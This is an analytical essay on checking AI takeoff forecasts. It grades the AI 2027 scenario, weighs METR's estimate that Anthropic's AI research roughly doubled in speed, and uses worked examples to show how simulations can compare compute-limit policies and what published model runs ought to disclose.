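| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
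| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In April 2025, Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030, later than his model's date of December 2028, because he thought the model probably contained unknown mistakes. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. The bugs found later support his caution, but he is judging one forecast by another, since nobody has built a superhuman coder.

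### Grading *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* is easier to check than a forecast of a single date because it describes events every few months from mid-2025. Its authors grade it by estimating how fast real events are moving compared with the scenario, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. They then speed up or slow down their forecasts to match.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. Results varied widely between metrics. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, *AI 2027* had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%.

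The overall figure depends on how the graders combine these results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the graders grouped predictions into categories before combining them, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders are less uncertain about compute than about what a given amount of it can achieve, so they preferred the lower figures. Their reason is good, but counting each prediction equally would also have been reasonable, and it would have made the scenario look considerably more accurate.

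The score for time horizons depends on which curve is treated as the prediction. METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate grew at 66% of the pace shown on the originally shared graph, which contained an error. It grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. Progress may have sped up, but the graders had also changed the metrics. They removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions, left out the leading Chinese company's compute for lack of data, and split research uplift into public and internal estimates. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen by less than a fifth of the predicted gain, so removing that benchmark would tend to raise the average even if nothing else had changed. The graders could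 separate the two effects by scoring the August data with February's metrics as well as the new ones.

### The weak result for research uplift

The February score for research uplift was only 17%. An essay in the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, since takeoff in the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the score was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting point, April 2025. They wrote the scenario before METR published the trial in which AI slowed developers down.

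A hypothetical example shows how this produces such a low score. Suppose a forecast put uplift at 1.3 at the start and 1.6 a year later, but the true values were 1.05 and 1.35. Uplift rose by 0.3, as predicted, but measured from the original estimate of 1.3 it rose by only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted gain.

The explanation makes the result less damaging, but the authors acknowledge that progress is still behind the forecast. A developer with an uplift of 1.35 gets less help from AI than one with an uplift of 1.6, even if both are improving equally fast. Lifland also points out that nobody can observe research uplift directly, so the score compares the authors' old guess with their new one.

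The August grading also found that China's government had apparently not consolidated the country's AI projects, which the scenario has it doing by mid-2026. In February the authors had already judged the race among US companies closer than predicted, with the leader ahead by no more than two months instead of three to nine. These errors matter for the scenario's account of competition, but the average pace doesn't include them.

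### From a score to a takeoff date

The score can be turned into a forecast by stretching the scenario's timeline to match the observed pace. Takeoff in *AI 2027* runs from the beginning to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after the scenario starts. At 65% of the pace, it would run from 32 to 51 months after the start, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. Adjusting for an expected slowdown in the growth of compute and staff moves takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In August, Kokotajlo used a pace of 75%, which puts the automated coder in mid-2027, and this led him to move his overall forecast one month earlier.

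This method assumes that takeoff will be slower than in the scenario by the same proportion as the months before it. The observations so far provide almost no evidence for that. In the three-path example used earlier, efficiency rises 3.5-fold in the first year if growth accelerates, threefold if it is steady and 2.7-fold if it fades. Suppose forecasters predicted the accelerating path and graded reality by how far along that path it had moved. Direct calculation gives these scores:

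| What actually happens | Score after 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth accelerates as predicted, but everything takes 25% longer | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Growth is steady | 90% | 81% | 73% |
| Growth fades | 82% | 69% | 60% |

After one year, all three cases score between 80% and 90%, within the range of the August grading, and steady growth scores best. The equation leads to a singularity only in the first case, after about 5.7 years. Changes in the score are more informative than its level, because the score stays constant only if reality is a slower version of the predicted path. The score for *AI 2027* rose between February and August, which would be some evidence for acceleration if the metrics had stayed the same.

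The real grading is even less informative about takeoff than this example, in which AI does all the research from the start. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled that by early 2026 in the scenario, AI makes software progress only 1.5 times as fast. Most of what the graders have checked therefore happened while people still did most of the research.

A good grade for the scenario also does not directly support the model published with it. The grade is better evidence about the authors' judgement than about their equations, because Lifland explained that the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late in the project, when changing the scenario's dates would have taken a lot of work. The takeoff forecast influenced the spacing of some milestones, but otherwise these forecasts mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

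### Signs of acceleration in 2026

A stronger research loop should make efficiency, and therefore ECI scores, rise faster. The highest score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, with no clear acceleration since 2024. This counts against a large acceleration among released models, but it does not rule out a small one, or an acceleration among unreleased models.

The share of research that AI leads is an earlier sign, because companies can hand over work before the results reach their AI models. Anthropic put this share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Continued growth would count against forecasting models in which AI remains only an assistant. However, the figure does not measure speed, and Anthropic used its own AI models to rate the work. It also differs from the automated share in METR's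 forecasting model, which Kwa put at 25% to 50% in January, when Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research.

Another indicator is whether AI is improving at real research tasks as well as on benchmarks. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, Ramez Naam (2026) reads OpenAI's results on such tasks as flat. If he is right, benchmark gains are not carrying over to the work the loop requires, and models that infer research ability from general capability will give dates that are too early.

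Direct estimates of the speed of progress have changed quickly. In the spring, Todd thought that Anthropic might be driving an acceleration but that it was too early to tell (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version of an August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered this more likely too high than too low.

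METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was based on eleven weeks of work with access to the company's internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

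The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Several of the models behind the estimate are unreleased. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7 without the newest of these models. The public record alone would therefore have shown a smaller change.

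The estimate also depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analysis choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, and the index covers only tasks whose results are easy to check.

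METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. In informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers those answers very weak evidence.

Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a twofold acceleration is several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Whether this is right depends on which of METR's figures one uses. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI makes software progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If AI caused 80% of the measured acceleration and software had previously supplied half of all progress, METR's main estimate implies a speedup of about 2.4 times, ahead of the scenario, while the figure that includes all developers implies about 1.6 times, behind it.

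Even a confirmed doubling would not show that acceleration can sustain itself. When the return to research is below 1, giving AI a growing share of the work still speeds up research, but the gain fades once there is little left to hand over. The doubling does count against models in which AI has hardly any effect on research before full automation. Earlier in the year, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic for overlooking the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation.

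Outsiders cannot check much of the new assessment, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make checking harder but argued that the redacted details could help other developers go faster. He promised Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

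### A fair forward test

According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's main estimate is right, that forecast was too low, and the result favours people who expected a larger speed-up. In a fair test of the models, modellers would likewise publish different forecasts of the same quantity before anyone knows the answer.

Forecasters already compare some of their predictions with outcomes. The AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI helped to analyse, collected predictions about AI progress in 2025. Respondents overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified (they predicted 88%, and the actual score was 81%) and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. The AI Futures Project announced a survey for 2026 that includes questions about uplift and public opinion.

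Individual forecasters have also made checkable predictions. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that Anthropic's forecast will be clearly wrong by mid-2027. It forecasts instead that AI may make research engineering about twice as fast by early 2027. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported that its January time-horizon forecast already looked too low by early March. Its prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal proved harder to judge than the author had assumed.

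These exercises test people's judgement. To test a model, its developers would have to publish a fixed version of the code and parameters, then score it twice, once using the model's own projections of compute and staff and once using the actual figures. A model that did badly only on the first score might still have sound equations, which could be true of the Full Takeoff Model. The developers would also have to fix the metrics, the baseline period and the weights in advance, so that they could not improve the score by dropping a metric.

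The test should use measurable quantities on which the models disagree. For the end of 2026, a path as fast as *AI 2027* gives an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks in the authors' old model and about a year in their new one. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that a model able to work for at least 16 hours was already near the upper limit of its tests, so longer tests are needed to tell which figure is closer.

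The essay in Second Thoughts argued that rival views of AI differ little in their predictions until AI is close to human ability in all areas. Lifland replied that useful evidence will appear earlier, but people will have to look for it carefully. The table shows how soon three possible paths would separate if Anthropic's models are now improving at twice the old rate. The figures are calculated directly from simple assumptions and measured in years of progress at the old rate.

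| Pace from now on | Progress after 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each year | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Stays at twice the old rate | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Doubles each year | 1.2 | 2.9 | 8.7 |

METR's confidence interval for the past year, 1.5 to 2.8 years of progress, covers nearly the whole spread in the one-year column. A six-month test would therefore probably not distinguish the paths, while a two-year test could do so clearly. On the fastest path, however, progress would by then be eight times as fast as the old rate. More precise measurements would make a shorter test possible.

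Models should also give probabilities instead of single numbers. Suppose one model gave a 60% chance to the result that occurred and its rival gave 20%. The result would favour the first model by three to one, so a reader who had given that model a 20% chance of being the better of the two should raise the chance to about 43%. Several such results would be stronger evidence, but only if they did not all depend on the same benchmark or company.

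The main obstacle is access to data. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. An outside evaluator could repeat METR's assessment every six months using the same index and baseline. To support a forward test, the evaluator would need permission to publish the scores, their uncertainty and the growth rates of compute and staff. The company could keep its research methods confidential.

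## Using the models for scenarios and policy comparisons

The evidence needed to validate a model depends on the kind of claim its user makes. A forward test evaluates a model's forecasts, but people also use simulations to explore scenarios and compare policies. For example, a government deciding whether to limit AI developers' compute needs to know whether the limit would work in most of the futures it has reason to worry about, but it may not need to know the year in which AI takes over research.

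| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability forecast | There is a 50% chance that AI does all coding by mid-2028 | A good record on similar questions, or well-supported probabilities for both the inputs and the equations |
| Conditional statement | If σ is 0.5 and compute stays fixed, growth in efficiency fades | Code that solves the equations correctly |
| Ranking of what to measure next | Learning σ would change the date more than learning λ | Defensible ranges for the inputs, and a similar ranking under several equations |
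| Policy comparison | Freezing compute delays automation more than a research tax does | A sound account of how each policy works, and runs across a wide range of futures |

A conditional statement can be true even if its condition never holds. Readers often mistake it for a forecast, which also requires evidence about how likely the condition is.

A policy comparison can tolerate some errors that would make a forecast useless. If a model predicts automation three years too early both with and without a compute limit, it may still correctly estimate how long the limit delays automation. But an error in how the model represents the limit's effect on research directly affects that estimate.

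### Exploratory modelling

*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) distinguishes predictive modelling from exploratory modelling, which uses computational experiments to reason about very uncertain systems. Bankes worked at RAND, where researchers had long argued about combat simulations. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the coming war. The supporters declined, saying the simulations were for insight. The sceptics wondered what such insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions.

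*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1992) treats a simulation run as an experiment that yields information about the model. The run establishes that "if we assume X, then Y follows computationally", which can surprise even the person who wrote the equations. A study then produces an argument, and a run supports one step in it. Bankes compares the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work through the details but doesn't make their conclusions more convincing.

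A single plausible run can refute a claim that something is impossible. For example, in the earlier case with an r of 0.75, growing compute kept progress fast, so an r below 1 does not always mean slow progress. A modeller can also test a policy under the assumptions least favourable to it. Neither kind of run shows how likely its outcome is.

The choice of runs is the weak point, because nobody can examine every plausible model. Bankes warns that modellers tend to represent in detail what they know how to model and ignore the rest. In simulations of AI, compute and labour are much easier to write equations for than research judgement or political reactions, so a hundred thousand runs may all leave out the same factor.

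### Adequacy for a purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. Adequacy depends on how well the model represents the world and on who uses it, how, and in what circumstances. The same simulation might be adequate for its developers, who know which inputs are guesses, but inadequate for a website visitor who reads off a predicted date.

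In one of Parker's examples, researchers wanted to screen and rank water policies for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands up to 2100. They needed a model fast enough to try many policies together with the people affected. They could not test it directly on that task, because at most one of their climate scenarios will happen. Instead, they checked whether the model correctly placed past lake levels above or below the point where serious damage begins, and whether simulated changes to the dikes reduced flood damage by a plausible amount.

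Comparisons of AI policies face the same obstacle, because nobody will observe the world both with and without a given compute limit. An indirect test could check whether the model reproduces the slowdown after a past event that cut one developer's compute, such as a delayed data centre. As Parker points out, such a test may provide only weak support if the test case differs much from the case of interest. A data centre delay while people still do most of the research would differ a great deal from a compute limit imposed once AI does most of it.

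When evaluators can't tell whether a model is adequate for prediction, Parker suggests asking whether it is adequate for something easier, such as showing that an outcome is possible. This approach suits most simulations of takeoff, but modellers should choose the easier purpose before they publish. If they predict a date and then, once it has passed, say they only meant to show it was possible, no evidence could count against the model.

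### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND turned exploratory modelling into a procedure called robust decision making. Analysts and the people affected first agree on the goals, the available policies and the main uncertainties. The analysts then run every policy in a large number of plausible futures and look for the conditions that distinguish futures where a policy meets its goals from those where it fails. They use those conditions to design better policies and repeat the process. A robust policy performs well across a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best in any one of them.

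In an early application, RAND researchers compared carbon taxes with subsidies for low-emission technology. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they searched for settings that were as different as possible but still reproduced the record from 1950 to 2000. Emissions for the mid-21st century differed by up to a factor of ten across the 1,611 resulting futures. A combination of taxes and subsidies was robust across these futures.

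A small example shows how the procedure might work for a limit on research compute. Suppose AI does all the research, and the same stock of chips runs both the AI researchers and their experiments. Labour and compute have equal weights, λ is 0.6, and efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year. The government wants efficiency to take at least five years to rise 100-fold. It can let compute triple every year, freeze it at its present level, or halve it and then freeze it.

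The table shows how long the 100-fold gain takes. The figures come from solving the research feedback equation directly, and no published model contains them.

| Future | No limit | Freeze | Halve and freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2, β = 0.4 | 2.0 years | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| σ = 2, β = 0.8 | 3.3 | 11.6 | 17.6 |
| σ = 0.5, β = 0.4 | 2.9 | 8.5 | 12.9 |
| σ = 0.5, β = 0.8 | 4.6 | 30 | 46 |

Without a limit, the government misses its target in all four futures. The freeze fails only if AI labour easily replaces compute (high σ) and improvements stay fairly easy to find (low β). In further runs with σ at 2, the freeze fails if β is just under 0.5 or lower. With β at 0.4, it fails if σ is above about 1.1, so it would fail under Whitfill and Wu's σ estimate of 2.58 but not under their estimate of about zero.

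Results also vary considerably between values of σ below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. With that σ and a β of 0.4, the 100-fold gain under the freeze takes 6.0 years, compared with 8.5 years when σ is 0.5.

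Halving compute meets the target in every future, but it may delay the benefits of AI by decades. Someone who considers each year beyond five as bad as each year short of it would prefer no limit, because the worst miss without one is three years, compared with 25 under the freeze and 41 under halving. We can't use the simulation to choose between these ways of scoring the policies, because they reflect different values.

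A policy that adapts can do better. Suppose the government freezes compute and reviews the decision after two years. By then, efficiency is still growing 2.8-fold a year in the future where the freeze would fail, and 2.1-fold or less in the other three. If the government halves compute only when growth exceeds 2.5-fold, the 100-fold gain takes 5.3 years in that future, and the other three are unaffected. But the government would have to measure growth accurately enough to tell 2.8-fold from 2.1-fold, and published estimates of today's growth differ by far more than that.

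The robustness of the result also depends on which futures were simulated. If efficiency initially grows fivefold a year, even halving compute at the start gives only 4.3 years in the worst case. All these runs assume that developers obey the limit and cannot move their research elsewhere.

### What modellers have done so far

*GATE* invites users in its abstract to explore AI's effects under different policy interventions, but its model overview describes the analysis of taxes, subsidies and labour market rules as something researchers could add. In the published version, users can change conditions that policies might influence, such as workers' ability to change tasks and how much investors undervalue research. A run in which investors value research fully could represent a perfect subsidy, but the model does not include the cost of funding it or the risk of subsidising the wrong research.

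Numerical errors matter especially in policy comparisons, because a small difference between two runs may come from the program's search rather than the policy. Epoch AI advises users to change GATE's inputs slightly and check whether the results change substantially. In a policy comparison, both runs need this check.

The AI Futures Model can now represent a compute limit more directly because it simulates the leading developer's training run. The AI Futures Project added this simulation while working on *AI 2040: Plan A*, and says it can use it to predict the effects of policies that reduce compute. In the revised model, a cut in compute can slow both the discovery of software improvements and the training needed to use them, since the same training run takes about twice as long on half the chips.

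Disagreement between models can also show researchers what to test. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI wrote *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, mentioned earlier. Whitfill also co-wrote the paper with the two conflicting estimates of σ, so he has seen that further analysis of the same records might settle little.

The compute example suggests one such experiment, in which researchers increase the labour of a group of AI agents tenfold and keep their compute for experiments the same. With λ at 0.6 and equal weights, progress should become 2.4 times as fast if σ is 2, but only 1.4 times as fast if σ is 0.5. A trial could plausibly detect that difference, although the result from a small project might not hold at the scale of a frontier developer.

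### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Climate researchers have already argued about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of future emissions without saying which were more likely. Stephen Schneider objected in 2001 that policymakers need probabilities to judge how serious a risk is, and that if experts refuse to provide them, less qualified people will guess. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that scientists cannot treat future societies like repeatable experiments. They argued that emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, and that a probability for each scenario would give a false impression of knowledge.

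Schneider's worry applies to AI scenarios too. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. That gives 512 combinations, which its researchers cut down and grouped into about ten types of scenario. They call the results "not predictive" and explain how they made the cuts. One rule excludes scenarios with powerful open-weight models (which anyone can download) unless large-scale misuse follows. The researchers chose this rule because misuse matters more to policymakers, though they say the excluded case is not unlikely. Counting scenarios to estimate the chance of misuse would therefore give far too high a figure.

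Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection is strongest when the reader's own decision is part of the scenario. A government considering a compute limit gains little from a forecast that already includes a 30% chance that it will impose one. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's documentation implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some of its modellers assumed there would be none. All of them now assume no deliberate slowdowns and give probabilities for the resulting dates.

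This division is sensible. The value of σ is a fact about research, so experts can reasonably give probabilities for it, even if they are rough. Whether to limit compute is a choice, so a model should show the results of each option. Some inputs fall between the two, such as future spending on chips, which depends partly on technology and partly on decisions by investors and governments.

When an input's probabilities are disputed, the analyst can ask how likely the bad conditions must be before the decision changes. Suppose a government accepts a 10% risk that the freeze fails. One adviser puts the chance of the dangerous combination of σ and β at 2% and another at 8%. Both estimates are below 10%, so both advisers would accept the freeze. If a third adviser says 30%, the disagreement is worth paying to resolve because it could change the decision.

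### How runs turn into predictions

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published corrections to *Guardian*, *Independent*, *Inc* and *Daily Mirror* articles about its forecasts. Some articles implied that the modellers had been confident that a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027. They had considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI when *AI 2027* appeared was 2028.

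Several articles then compared the old most likely year with the new model's output at median inputs, so they reported a longer delay than the change in the forecasters' own views. Kokotajlo's median had moved back about two and a half years, to December 2030. The most likely date can be much earlier than the median because such forecasts usually have a long tail of late dates. For example, a lognormal forecast with a median of five years and a 90% range from 1 to 26 years has a most likely time of 1.8 years.

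A run with every input at its median may not produce the median outcome. Suppose a project has two stages, and each independently takes 1, 2 or 10 years with equal probability. The median for each stage is two years, so a run at median inputs takes four years. But the median total across the nine equally likely combinations is 11 years.

The same articles treated the default run on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view. That run used Lifland's inputs, and the two men's median dates for AGI were about four years apart. The modellers had stated on the website whose inputs the run used, but they concede that they had not reported the comparable figures very prominently. They have since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default, so readers are less likely to attribute the run to the wrong person, but they can still mistake a single run for a forecast. GATE's default run, which shows 23% growth in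 2027, could be misread in the same way, although Epoch AI states that the model's outputs are not its forecasts.

### What to disclose

Most of these mistakes would be harder to make if the essential facts appeared next to the result, since journalists and officials may never open the documentation. At a minimum, a published run should state:

- whether it is a forecast, a conditional statement, a ranking or a policy comparison, and what it assumes about deliberate slowdowns
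- whether a date is the most likely one, the median of many runs or the output at median inputs, together with the range
- who chose the inputs, whether they had seen the results first, and how they adjusted the output afterwards
- which inputs had a range and which stayed fixed
- which other equations the modellers tried, and whether any of them reversed the conclusion
- the version of the code, the date of the latest data and the checks for numerical error.

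Modellers can summarize this in a caption. For the compute freeze, it might read: "This is a conditional policy comparison, not a forecast. If AI does all the research and efficiency initially triples each year, a 100-fold gain takes 4.2 to 30 years under a freeze, depending on σ and β. We varied only those two inputs and assigned them no probabilities. The equation leaves out training time, evasion and foreign competitors."
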